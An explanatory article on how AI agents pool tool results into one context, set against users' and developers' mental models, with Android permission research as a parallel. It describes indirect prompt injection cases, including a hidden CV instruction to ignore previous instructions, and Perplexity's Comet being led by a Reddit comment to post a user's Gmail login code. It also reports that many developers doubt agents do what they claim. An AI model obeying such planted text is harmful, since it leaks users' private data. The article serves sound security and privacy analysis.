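# How people picture the boundaries inside AI agents, and how information actually flows

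## How an agent combines its tools, data and instructions

In an AI agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions through tools, in a loop, to complete a task. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines it similarly in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The tools might search the web, read a mailbox, edit a file or put a meeting in a calendar.

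Most agents collect what their connected services return into one text, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it. The services themselves may well be separate, and people usually set them up one at a time, on a settings page that gives the mailbox, the calendar and the file store each its own button and permission. This makes it easy to wrongly picture separate compartments inside the agent. Such a picture is part of a person's mental model, their working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do and decide what is safe.

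A component is anything that gives an agent input or acts for it: a tool, a connected service, a memory store, a document source or another agent. A connector is a ready-made link between an assistant and an outside service such as a mailbox or file store. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard launched in November 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under MCP, an application called the host connects a model to outside programs called servers, which supply tools and data. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a flight booking, where the chat application is the host and the airline booking system is the server, offering tools for finding flights, choosing seats and paying. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, developers routinely give an agent hundreds or thousands of tools across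 dozens of servers.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual loop. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. It doesn't run anything itself, so the application runs the tool, then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. At each step, the model rereads the whole conversation, which has grown since the previous step. This text is the context, which is everything the model reads before its next step, including instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and earlier messages.

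Some of the context is there before the user types anything. Each tool comes with a tool description, where its supplier explains to the model what the tool does and when to use it. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows how the company's programming interface builds these descriptions into the system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context, alongside whatever the developer wrote there. The guide calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. The descriptions are meant to steer the model, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can bias its choices before any tool has returned a result.

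In a hypothetical example, an agent has access to a calendar, personal notes and web search. The user asks it to find a day next week for lunch with Priya, pick somewhere near her office and send her an invitation.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The application's instructions, three tool descriptions, the request | The developer, the tools' suppliers, the user | Asks the calendar for next week's events |
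| 1 | Midday meetings on Monday, Wednesday and Friday | The user, and colleagues who sent invitations | Searches the notes for Priya |
| 2 | A note with Priya's email address, her office on Mill Lane, that she is coeliac, and that she is leaving her job in March (not public) | The user | Searches the web for a gluten-free lunch near Mill Lane, open on Tuesday or Thursday |
| 3 | Extracts from restaurant websites; the Copper Pot has a gluten-free menu and closes on Tuesdays | Strangers | Creates a Thursday event at the Copper Pot and invites Priya |
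| 4 | A confirmation that the invitation went out | The calendar service | Tells the user that lunch is booked |

Each row only adds text to the context. The agent chose Thursday because the calendar ruled out three days and a restaurant's website ruled out a fourth. It chose that restaurant because of a private note. If any of these had been missing, the invitation might have been different. The news about Priya's job was irrelevant to lunch, but the agent retrieved it with the rest of the note, and it was still in the context when the model wrote a web search and then the invitation.

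Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write the loop as a short algorithm. The agent starts a message list M with the system prompt p and the user's request u. At each step the model produces an output x from the whole list, and the agent appends x and then the tool's result r. Before step k, counting from zero, the list is

M = [p, u, x₀, r₀, x₁, r₁, …, xₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁]

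and the next output is xₖ = LLM(M). The model is a function of the entire list. Nothing in this setup restricts a web result to later web searches, or keeps a note away from the calendar.

The model does not always read everything available to the agent. Anthropic has released a search tool that lets the model look up tool descriptions when it needs them, instead of having thousands of them in the context from the start. Anthropic also lets agents call tools from program code, so that intermediate results don't pile up in the context whether or not they are useful, as they do with ordinary tool calls. An agent whose context is nearly full may also replace the older part with a summary. These methods reduce the amount of text in the context, but all the text that remains still shares one space.

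### Three questions inside the word "isolation"

A trust boundary is a line in a system that data or instructions should not cross unchecked. Calling an agent's services isolated means that such lines exist between them, but doesn't specify what the lines stop. Jing and colleagues count five places where an agent system can lose isolation: between the agent and its user, its tools, the actions it executes and other agents, and between the whole system and its environment. For someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox, it is more useful to ask who holds the login credentials, where data can travel, and what text can change the agent's next action than to ask whether the services are isolated.

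Credentials are the part that engineers know how to separate. In the lunch example, the calendar's access token can stay with the calendar server, without ever reaching the notes server or the model, which gets only the tool's description and results. MCP gives each server its own connection to the host, and its designers state that servers should not be able to "see into" one another. Real deployments can fall well short of this, even though the remedy is known. Errico and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication switched on.

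Handling credentials securely does not stop an agent from sharing other data. When the agent searched for a gluten-free lunch near Mill Lane, it gave a search company a detail about Priya's health and the street where she works. It shared no password, and it had permission both to read the notes and to search the web.

This is the difference between access control, the rules about who may use which resource, and information flow, the path by which data, or its influence on later actions, moves from one part of a system to another. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes access control as gating data at the source, and information-flow control as following the data onward and limiting where it may go. The survey also describes compositional leakage, in which several responses that each comply with policy together disclose something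 that none of them discloses alone. The lunch search partly resembles this, because its query to an outside company combined the health detail and the street from the notes with the two possible days from the calendar.

Influence can also run the other way. The Copper Pot's website received nothing private from the user, yet a line on it about opening hours changed what the agent wrote into the user's calendar. Web search gives anyone with a website a chance to add text to the context the agent uses to decide what to do with the calendar and the notes. A person who thinks about connectors only in terms of who can read what will miss this, because web search gives access only to public information and so looks like the harmless one.

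Pirch and colleagues looked for barriers of this kind in four widely used open-source agents that people run on their own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context, even those with serious protections elsewhere. IronClaw confines tools that it calls directly to a workspace folder and an approved list of web addresses, and NemoClaw runs the entire agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. These measures limit what a tool's code can access, but not how the tool's output can affect the model's next decision.

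When a user chains several programs together in a script, the operating system prevents them from reading one another's memory, and results pass between them only through explicit channels such as a pipe or a temporary file. Pirch and colleagues saw no deliberate attempt at similar separation in the agents they studied, but they think it is feasible to give each tool call its own small context with defined inputs and outputs. Their sample leaves out hosted and managed coding assistants, which control their environments more tightly, so the finding doesn't show that every agent lacks such separation. The loop in Anthropic's documentation does have the same basic structure, with each tool's output going back into one conversation.

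### Eight grants and 56 pairs

In the lunch example, the user gives three permissions, one for each connector. Each connector could affect the other two, which makes six directed pairs, and one harmless request used four of them. The calendar supplied the days for the web search. The notes supplied the street and the diet for the web search, and Priya's address for the calendar invitation. The web supplied the place and the day for the calendar. The two pairs leading into the notes went unused. An attacker would be most interested in the pair from the web to the notes, because its use would mean that a stranger's page had caused the agent to look something up in private files.

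With n connectors, there are n × (n − 1) ordered pairs. Order matters because notes shaping a web search and a web page shaping a notes search are different events with different risks. A user with eight connectors sees eight grants, but a shared context allows up to 8 × 7 = 56 ways one connected service could affect another. A ninth connector adds 16 more pairs but only one more line on the settings page.

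The figure of 56 is an upper bound on the possibilities, most of which will never matter. A connector that returns only a temperature leaves little room for instructions, and one that the agent never calls contributes at most its tool descriptions. In another respect 56 is too low, because some of the worst cases involve three services. Errico and colleagues describe an attack in which one system supplies malicious instructions, another holds the sensitive data and a third carries the data out. Eight connectors can fill those three roles in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways, not counting cases where one connector fills two roles.

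Nobody routinely checks these combinations when an agent is set up. Connecting two business systems used to be a job for engineers, who read the specifications and built in safeguards. Errico and colleagues observe that with MCP, end users make the connections themselves and leave the agent to work out how to use data from one system in another, with no validation or tracing of what flows between them. In their example, a product manager connects a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system to help with daily work. Each connection is reasonable, but the product manager may not know that a sentence in a customer's support ticket can now affect what the agent does in the data warehouse.

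### When data works as an instruction

The agent was right to let the Copper Pot's opening hours change its plan, since an agent that ignored what it read would be useless. But the same page could also contain an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, for any assistant arranging a visit to paste its notes on the guests into the invitation and send the restaurant a copy. The model would receive the opening hours and the instruction in the same way, as part of a search result.

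That second line would be an indirect prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system can still instruct the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, by hiding a sentence in their CV.

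The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which somebody types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. David C argues that language models don't allow this separation, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed the database attack. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

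Developers label each stretch of text in the context with a role marker showing whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool. Companies also train models to rank system text above user text and to treat tool results as information, never as orders. This training helps, and most of the models tested in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ignored plain commands planted in web pages. But the markers are part of the same stream of text, and they work only as far as the model has learned to respect them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* also examined the internal workings of several models and found that they judge who is speaking more by the style of a passage than by its marker. A model can therefore give a web page written like a user's request some of the authority meant for the user. The markers only guide the model, and an enforced barrier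 would require code outside it that blocked an action however persuasive the text behind it.

So it matters a good deal what a misled agent is able to do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test that people can apply without knowing anything about the model. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text could reach the model
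- a way to communicate with the outside world

The lunch agent has all of them. The notes are private, web search brings in strangers' text, and the calendar can send an invitation to any address. None of the three connectors looks alarming by itself, so a user could approve each one without making an obvious mistake. A single connector can also combine them. A mailbox holds private letters, accepts mail from anybody and can send replies. Data can also leave without a messaging tool. Willison notes that any web request will do, including one that only loads an image.

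The test covers only theft, so it misses attacks that don't need to send data out, such as an injected instruction to delete next week's meetings. For theft, Willison lists more than a dozen demonstrations against commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route that data took out of the system, which left the model as likely to follow injected instructions as before. This works when one company controls the whole product. A user who combines tools from several suppliers has no such company to rely on, and Willison advises that user to avoid the combination altogether. He has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep trying.

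### How browsers keep sites apart

People have good reason to expect separation, because their web browsers provide it. Someone can have a bank open in one tab and a dubious website in the next, and the dubious site can't read the bank page. Browsers enforce this through the same-origin policy, which MDN's *Same-origin policy* defines as a restriction on how a document or script from one origin can interact with a resource from another. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of a security course textbook, explains that an origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a page's address. The browser compares these as strings of characters and doesn't judge whether a site seems trustworthy, so the wording on a page can't affect the result.

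The browser's separation between sites has gaps. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that a page can run scripts from other origins and that sites can opt out of some of the restrictions. Once a page loads an outside script, the browser treats what the script writes as the page's own. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) found that, on 1,270 real web pages, browsers attribute 58.7% of the elements that third parties create or modify to the site itself. Even so, the browser applies a fixed rule regardless of what any text says.

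The same-origin policy only forbids one site's code from touching another site's page, so an agent that operates a browser can get around the policy without breaking it. Iqbal describes how such agents take in a page as a screenshot or plain text, in which an advertisement and the site's own checkout button look like the same kind of thing. The agent can then carry what it has read to another site where the user is logged in. *Agentic Browser Security*, from the maker of the Brave browser, demonstrated this on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit post, and a comment under the post contained instructions. Comet went to the user's Gmail, read a one-time login code and posted it, with the user's email address, as a reply on Reddit. Reddit's code never touched Gmail's page, so this did not violate the policy, which Brave called "effectively useless" in that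 situation.

The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* tested several agentic browsers in January and February 2026. It demonstrated cross-origin data theft using ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, and found that the same attack would be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if an injection succeeded. It concluded that in several of today's agentic browsers, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

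## What Android permissions showed about users' understanding

A browser keeps websites apart by a fixed rule, without asking the user. Android, Google's phone operating system, also keeps apps apart, but it asks the phone's owner to decide what each app may use. Android is the best-studied earlier case of people approving access and then being unable to see it used.

Early versions of Android asked users to approve an app's permissions only once, when they installed it. An app started with few privileges and needed a permission for anything sensitive, such as reading the phonebook or sending a text message. Android 2.2 had 134 of these permissions. The developer listed the ones the app needed, and the user saw the list after pressing "Download", on the last page before the app installed. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

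### Who read the list, and who understood it

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, checked whether this page worked as a warning. In September 2011 they advertised a survey inside Android apps in the US and Canada, offering a free song, and got 308 usable responses. People tend to exaggerate their caution when answering surveys, so a month later the researchers also watched 25 Android users from the San Francisco Bay Area install apps on their own phones. The researchers met them in a coffee shop, introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security. They asked each person to find and install a parking app and then a coupon app, and to explain their choice of coupon app as they made it.

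In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people looked (the researchers left out one who had never installed an app without help). Another 10 knew the list existed but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it. The rate was about 17% in both studies, though with only 24 people, the coffee shop rate could plausibly be anything from 5% to 37%. Three of those who didn't look said they used to. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so they had seen many.

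Understanding was worse. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The scoring was strict, since a correct answer meant ticking every right option and no wrong ones, and more than half of the answers included at least one right option. People often had roughly the right idea but misjudged how far a permission went, and the page's large category headings probably made this worse. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who correctly thought it let the app place calls.

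The coffee-shop participants also had to say whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app lacked the permission, 11 thought it could send messages anyway, often because it had internet access or something to do with phone calls. One of these 11 had done some Android programming but didn't know whether texting needed its own permission. Felt and colleagues concluded that users can't work out what an app is unable to do unless they know which other permissions exist.

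Permissions did help some people. Five participants described specific apps they had refused to install because of permissions, although two of the five understood very little of what they read. A similar share of participants, 20%, both knew about the warnings and explained at least 70% of them correctly. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

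### What apps did after installation

Even a user who understood the whole permission list would not have known when an app used its access. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record every request for a protected resource, and 36 people used the modified phones as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, over 100,000 per person per day. For 75.1% of requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% of requests came while the screen was off.

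Most of the invisible requests were mundane, and the most frequent kind only checked the state of the network connection. But apps also requested the phone's location thousands of times a day. They usually inferred it from phone masts or nearby Wi-Fi networks rather than GPS, so the GPS warning icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

The researchers then looked only at 12 permissions that earlier work had said should need the user's consent at the time of the request, covering location, text messages and browser history. Apps made 11,598 such requests per person per day. In 5,111 of these cases the app received sensitive data, about once every 17 seconds on average.

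At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made one of these requests. They would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app didn't need the data for its job. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Participants would have blocked 43% of requests from apps running in the background, compared with 29% from apps they could see.

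Participants made these judgments in hindsight and faced no consequences for refusing. Some of the requests they wanted to block may have been necessary for the apps to work. AppFence, an earlier system that let users withhold data from apps or supply fake data, broke a third of the apps its developers tested. So the 35% figure is better evidence of how often apps surprised people than of how often people would refuse in practice.

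### Contextual integrity

When Wijesekera and colleagues modelled the participants' choices, the app's name and visibility helped predict what a person would block while using the phone, but adding the type of permission made the model fit worse. Someone happy to give a map their location may not want to give it to an alarm clock, so asking whether location is "private" isn't very useful.

The study took its approach from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory's central idea is that information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. In the 2004 version, one kind of norm covers what is appropriate to reveal in a setting, and another covers how that information may spread. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, for whom it is appropriate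 to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes an information flow using five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). That condition could be, for example, consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a sale. All five must be specified, because changing one can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

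Consider a hypothetical weather app that has permission to read the phone's location:

| Parameter | The user checks the forecast | The company sells the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's phone | The weather company |
| Recipient | The weather company | A data broker |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Current location | Current location |
| Transmission principle | Sent when the user opens the app, to fetch a local forecast | Sold without the user's knowledge |

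The first flow is what most people expect from a weather app. The second involves the same person and data but a different recipient and condition. Android's location permission controls only whether the app can read the location. It applies equally to a reading at breakfast with the app open and one at three in the morning, and it doesn't control the sale of the data.

Wijesekera and colleagues used the theory loosely, because they counted a flow as appropriate if the user thought it was. Nissenbaum rejects individual control as the only test. For example, a doctor may have good reason to report an infectious disease to public health officials even if the patient objects, because reporting it serves the purposes of healthcare. Nissenbaum also favors existing norms by default, while allowing that a new practice may turn out to be better. That default is harder to apply to a new technology,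 because people may not have settled on norms for it.

### TaintDroid and the data's next step

The second column of the table describes something a permission screen can't show. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) describes a modified version of Android that detects it using taint tracking. The system attaches a label, or taint, to sensitive data when an app reads it. The label stays with the data as the app copies it or combines it with other data. If labelled data is about to be sent over the network, the system can report what the data is and where it is going.

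When the researchers ran 30 popular apps in 2010, they found 20 that potentially misused private information. The journal version of *TaintDroid* reports a similar fraction when they tested apps again in 2012. The misuse is only "potential" because tracking can establish that an app sent a location to an advertising company, but a person has to decide whether that was acceptable. Users had already granted the permissions these apps needed, so the permission system allowed the transfers.

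TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy test by 32% and had a negligible effect on ordinary interactive apps. Following influence is much harder than following copies of data. If an app reads a message and then decides whether to switch on the GPS, the command may contain nothing from the message. Tracking such influence across programming languages would slow programs more than tenfold, by one 2011 estimate. Labels would also spread until the system blocked far too much. Designers who label an agent's data face a similar problem.

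### Apps that act for other apps

Permissions also depend on an app without access staying without it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this can fail, using a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

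The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own license, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given action. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user could then give the compiler only a file they already had the right to write to, and the compiler would use its own capability only to write the statistics.

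Android had the same weakness, because apps could send each other requests. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) described how an app without a permission could get a more privileged app to act for it. For example, pressing a button in the phone's Settings app sent a message to a component that turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. That component accepted the same message from any app, so apps that the user had never allowed to control these functions could switch them too.

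The researchers examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They found that 320 of them, or 37%, were at risk because they held significant permissions and had an unprotected component that other apps could call. Some of these apps may not have been vulnerable, since the component might not do anything sensitive. To find real flaws, the researchers traced paths through the code of the at-risk built-in apps and tried attacks. In 5 of the 16 built-in apps, they found 15 working paths, all of which ran in the background with no visible sign. Their tool couldn't follow every path, so there were probably more.

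Felt and colleagues proposed a defence that reduces an app's permissions whenever a less privileged app sends it a message. If the deputy D has the set of permissions P(D) and the requester R has P(R), then after the message

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R)

so D keeps only the permissions that both apps have. If D can send texts and read the location, and R can read the location and use the camera, D can only read the location while handling R's request. Android would normally start a separate copy of D for this, so that the user's own copy kept its full permissions. This blocked all the attacks they had found in the built-in apps. It didn't stop a privileged app from passing on private data that it had obtained legitimately, a problem they left to tools like TaintDroid.

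### Asking at the time of use

By 2011, iPhones and web browsers already asked for some permissions when an app or site first needed them. Google had avoided this on Android because it thought frequent prompts would teach people to press "OK" without reading. But the 2012 study by Felt and colleagues found that people dismissed the installation page in much the same way. The page also couldn't show what a permission was for. In 2015, Android 6.0 introduced prompts at the time of use, and later versions let users grant location access only once or only while an app was in use.

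This was an improvement, because a user could refuse one request and keep the app, and could often guess the request's purpose from what was on the screen. Android Permissions Remystified gives some idea of how much the screen helps. Choosing from five options, participants correctly identified what an app was accessing 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it was in the background, so they were wrong more often than right even with the app in front of them.

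A user's answer to a prompt on first use is also a poor guide to whether they would allow later uses. Someone might reasonably let an app read their location while they look for a bus stop, without expecting it to continue overnight. Asking every time would be worse, since no one could answer 5,111 prompts a day. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested asking only when a request was likely to surprise the user. They also wanted developers to explain their requests, citing a study in which iPhone users approved requests more often when they came with an explanation. But more approvals don't necessarily mean better decisions, especially when the app's developer writes the explanation.

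*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a machine-learning model that would infer when circumstances had changed, so that a person who had allowed a request once would not be asked again in a similar situation. The most useful clues were which app was on the screen and whether the requesting app was visible. Neither clue shows where the data goes after the app receives it.

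### What carries over to agents

Connecting a mailbox to an agent is much like installing an Android app in 2011. The user approves a category of access in advance and then sees little of how the agent uses it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither of Android's methods suits agents well. Permission at installation depends on the developer knowing what the app will need, but an agent often works this out during the task. Permission at the time of use suits an app that needs a handful of resources, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one request, and constant prompts would tire people out and defeat the purpose of delegating. Wu and colleagues think advance permission could still work for logging in to services. Even an attentive user may struggle to judge an agent's prompt, because the information needed may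 lie in earlier steps, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

Android's researchers also had two advantages. The operating system enforced the separation between apps, so data and requests had to pass through channels it could monitor, and an app's code stayed the same until its next update. Felt and colleagues could examine the Settings app's code, trace a path from an incoming message to the GPS switch and know that the same path existed on every Android 2.2 phone. An agent's program code may be just as fixed, but its sequence of actions depends on what the model receives as input. Reviews would also help less with agents, because a warning about an app applies to everyone who installs it, whereas an agent's behaviour depends partly on which other tools the user has connected and what those tools return.

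One coffee-shop participant thought that an app could combine its access to personal information, phone calls and the network to send a text message. This was wrong, because Android required a separate permission for texting. The same worry would be reasonable about an agent, which can combine tools to do things that no single permission describes.

The defence against re-delegation had an exception that matters more for agents than for phones. A privileged app that requested something from a less privileged one kept all its permissions after receiving the reply. Felt and colleagues knew that a malicious reply could mislead the privileged app, but they considered this uncommon, and removing the exception would have stopped many apps from working together. For an agent, every tool result is such a reply, and indirect prompt injection works by putting instructions in it. Removing the exception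 for agents would be safer but very restrictive. The lunch agent would lose access to the calendar as soon as it read the Copper Pot's website, so it couldn't send Priya the invitation.

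## How users and developers picture an agent's data flow

The Android participants had to say what one app could do with one permission. Someone using an AI agent has more to work out, because a request may pass through the company that runs the model and then through other companies. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to draw the route they thought their data took.

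### Two hotel bookings

The participants were 18 to 62 years old, and all of them had used a chatbot before. Each tried to book a hotel in New York twice, once with Google's Gemini and once with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and about half used Gemini first. Gemini searched Google Hotels, which Google also owns. ChatGPT used the travel company Expedia's plugin, an add-on that connects ChatGPT to an outside service. The researchers provided the prompts, a shared account and fake personal details. They stopped participants just before the booking went through and showed them a screenshot of a successful one. Participants then drew a diagram of where their data had gone, explaining it as they drew.

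Wang and colleagues found four mental models in the drawings and named each one after the chatbot's role.

| Model | Route in the drawing | Gemini | ChatGPT | Trust in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 | Separate from trust in the company |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, plugin | 4 | 0 | Follows trust in the company, though the two are distinct |
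| Representation | User, chatbot and company as one, plugin (if any) | 4 | 0 | The same as trust in the company |
| Agent | User, chatbot, plugin | 9 | 21 | The company is not in the picture |

In the Key Player model, the chatbot handles most of the booking, collecting the customer's details and exchanging data with its parent company to complete it. One participant with this model thought Google probably had stricter rules for personal data than Gemini. His drawing also had a question mark for some other recipient, which he called a "black box".

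People with the Medium model saw Gemini as a window to Google, and thought Google dealt with the hotel. People with the Representation model didn't distinguish Gemini from Google, which could make them more or less trusting. One person wouldn't give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was fairly relaxed about it because Google was familiar.

In the Agent model, the chatbot sends the request to a booking service and returns the results. Nine people pictured Gemini this way, with Google Hotels as the booking service and no separate role for Google. All 21 pictured ChatGPT this way, with Expedia as the service, and left out OpenAI.

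### Why ChatGPT worried people less

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. This surprised the researchers, because people usually worry less when one company provides the whole service than when it involves third parties.

Their explanation is that people looked for clues about how the system worked, and ChatGPT provided a better one, an Expedia icon that appeared during the search. People could tell where the request was going, and they already knew Expedia, so using it through ChatGPT felt much like finding it through a search engine. People who don't picture OpenAI as part of the data flow have no reason to ask what it might do with the data. Gemini showed an icon too, for Google Hotels, but most people overlooked it or considered it part of Google. They also had opinions about Google, and one participant said that it stored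 people's data and used it "to sell us more stuff".

The individual answers suggest that the simpler picture is only part of the explanation. The nine people who held the Agent model for Gemini also held it for ChatGPT, so they left out the parent company both times. Yet eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Something other than the model they held must explain that difference, and Expedia's reputation is an obvious possibility. Another difference is that ChatGPT gave users a link to finish booking on Expedia's website, whereas Gemini appeared to make the booking itself. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive. The study didn't test a plugin from an unfamiliar company, which might have worried people more.

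### The drawings and the real route

Wang and colleagues considered all four models incomplete or inaccurate. The biggest omission in the Agent drawings is the parent company. OpenAI runs the model behind ChatGPT, so it receives what the user types before Expedia does. Twelve participants did include Google in their pictures of Gemini. The more complicated pictures went with more worry, but they were also more accurate on this point.

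OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, custom tools that developers can add to a GPT, a customized version of ChatGPT. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) explains that the descriptions of a GPT's Actions share one context, as an agent's tool descriptions usually do, and that when someone uses an Action, the model sends data to the Action's server, where OpenAI's controls for deleting data may not apply.

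The researchers collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024 and used a language model to classify the data requested in each Action's specification. A fifth of the Actions requested ten or more data items. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies, and some GPTs contained Actions for advertising and tracking. An accurate drawing might therefore need to include recipients the user has no way of knowing about. However, the researchers based these figures on the specifications and did not observe real users' data being sent.

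The drawings also don't fully show what happens to the data that comes back. Several participants knew that the booking service returned data to the chatbot. In the explanations that Wang and colleagues quote, the chatbot then displays the hotels and waits for the user to choose. No quoted participant mentions that the reply could also influence the model, as the Copper Pot's opening hours did. Participants had little reason to mention this, because the researchers had asked them where their own data went.

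A more serious limit is that each booking used only one plugin, so the drawings can't show whether people imagine a boundary between two connected services.

Google renamed Bard as Gemini partway through the interviews, and by the time the researchers submitted their paper, both chatbots had stopped asking for financial details. The study is therefore better evidence of how people form mental models from logos and reputations than of how many people would draw each model today.

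### Memory, screens and sign-ins

People also imagine boundaries between one conversation and the next. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants believed that a chatbot's memory lasted only as long as the current chat, and some started a new chat to clear it. This can work if the chatbot has no long-term memory. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that many products keep logs, profiles and documents outside the model and insert selected parts into later prompts. Private details from an old chat may therefore still reach a new one.

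Others think agents have more access than they do. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate a screen. Although 11 of them had postgraduate degrees, many had no clear idea what the agents collected or shared. Some thought that an agent could collect company files stored on their laptop, which the researchers counted as a mistake. Uncertainty about data flow can therefore cause unnecessary worry as well as false confidence. But one participant came close to describing the attack on the Comet browser, saying that whoever gained control of the browser could get into an email account that was already logged in and send its contents elsewhere.

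In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each person did two 20-minute tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with OpenAI's Operator or Manus, both general-purpose agents that could control a remote computer. Users could take control of the computer themselves with a "Take Over" button.

People were particularly confused when they asked Operator to make slides, because it tried to use Google Slides and repeatedly asked them to take over and sign in. Some had expected it to make the slides itself and didn't realize it needed another company's service. One participant thought it was refusing to do the work: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." Another didn't want to give the agent their Google account information. That worry is reasonable, but an agent that controls a signed-in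 browser can read or change things in the account without the password.

Despite this confusion, participants generally rated the agents' usability as good or excellent. People can be pleased with an agent's work without knowing which companies were involved. Shome and colleagues studied usability and didn't ask participants to trace their data, and OpenAI has since made Operator part of ChatGPT Agent. The study therefore supports only the general point that these boundaries are unclear to beginners.

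### What developers say they understand

Software developers should find it easier to picture an agent's data flow. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Most used AI assistants every day, most commonly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers then surveyed 115 other practitioners, basing the survey on the interview findings.

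In the survey of 115 people, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% said they partly understood and 0.9% said they didn't understand at all. But 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were really doing what they said they were doing. Since 84 people claimed full understanding and 72 had doubts, at least 41 respondents (84 + 72 − 115), more than a third, must be in both groups.

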